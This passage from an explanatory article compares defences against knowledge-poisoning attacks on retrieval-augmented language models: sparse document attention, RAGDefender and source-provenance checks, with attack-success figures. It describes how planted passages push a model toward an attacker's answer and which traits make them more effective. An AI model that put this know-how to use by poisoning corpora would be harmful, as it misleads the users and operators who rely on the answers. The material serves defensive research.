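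Unlike a retriever, TrustRAG and GuardRAG use embeddings to compare passages with each other. Here it is an advantage that embeddings can match the same claim in different words. But they only show that passages say similar things. A defence needs other evidence to decide whether the passages agree independently or an attacker coordinated them.

### Keeping passages apart

A filter that looks for groups can't catch a single planted passage. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) leave every passage in the prompt but change the language model's attention. Normally, each retrieved passage can draw on all earlier ones through self-attention. Their method, sparse document attention, sets the attention weights between different passages to zero. The question and the answer can still draw on every passage.

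The researchers tested this on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They put planted passages directly among the retrieved ones, so the results cover only what happens after retrieval. The comparison includes RAGDefender, a filter that uses similarity between passages. The table gives results in percent for Natural Questions with Llama, again with the attacker's answer first and the correct answer second.

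| Planted passages | Standard attention | Sparse document attention | RAGDefender | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 / 33 | 17 / 37 | 33 / 28 | 17 / 31 |
| 2 of 5 | 52 / 25 | 39 / 23 | 19 / 35 | 16 / 31 |
| 3 of 10 | 55 / 20 | 43 / 20 | 20 / 38 | 14 / 34 |

The two defences suit different attacks. Sparse attention more than halved the success rate of attacks that used a single planted passage, while RAGDefender needed at least two similar passages to work well. Using both gave the lowest attack success, or tied for it, in every row, though RAGDefender alone gave more correct answers when the attacker planted several passages. With sparse attention alone, many answers that no longer matched the attacker's were still wrong.

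Dekel and colleagues argue that standard attention lets planted passages distort how the model represents honest ones. That can't explain the results for one planted passage, because it came last in the prompt, and in a left-to-right model later passages can't affect how earlier ones are represented. The defence may have helped there by preventing the honest passages from affecting how the planted one was represented. The researchers report similar results with the planted passage in other positions, so the defence seems to work, though the reason is unclear.

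Planted passages also did more harm when their embeddings were closer to those of the honest passages. With sparse attention, the closest ones available succeeded for 23% of questions and the most distant for 15%. A false passage that closely resembles the honest ones is also harder for grouping filters to isolate.

Sparse attention requires control over the language model's internals, so an operator who rents a model through a commercial service usually can't use it. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until the researchers briefly trained the model further.

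### Checking who wrote a passage

None of the seven defences that Zhang's group tested checks where a passage came from. Agreement among five similar passages is some evidence that a claim is true if they come from five established publishers, but not if they all come from one new account, and the text alone doesn't settle which is the case. An operator could therefore count sources instead of passages, and limit how many of the top results come from any one source.

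Counting sources requires the system to record the source separately from the text, because the attacker controls the text. It is also less useful when the whole corpus comes from one website. An operator who uses Wikipedia would need to know who made each edit and when. The operator could also wait before indexing recent edits, to give volunteers time to remove vandalism.

Source checks also have drawbacks. A strict list of approved publishers leaves out reliable small sites, which may be the only ones that cover an obscure subject. A trusted source can be wrong, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account can plant a document under a trusted name. Still, the rewording that can raise a passage's score under BM25, an embedding model or a hybrid of the two cannot get it past a check on who submitted it.
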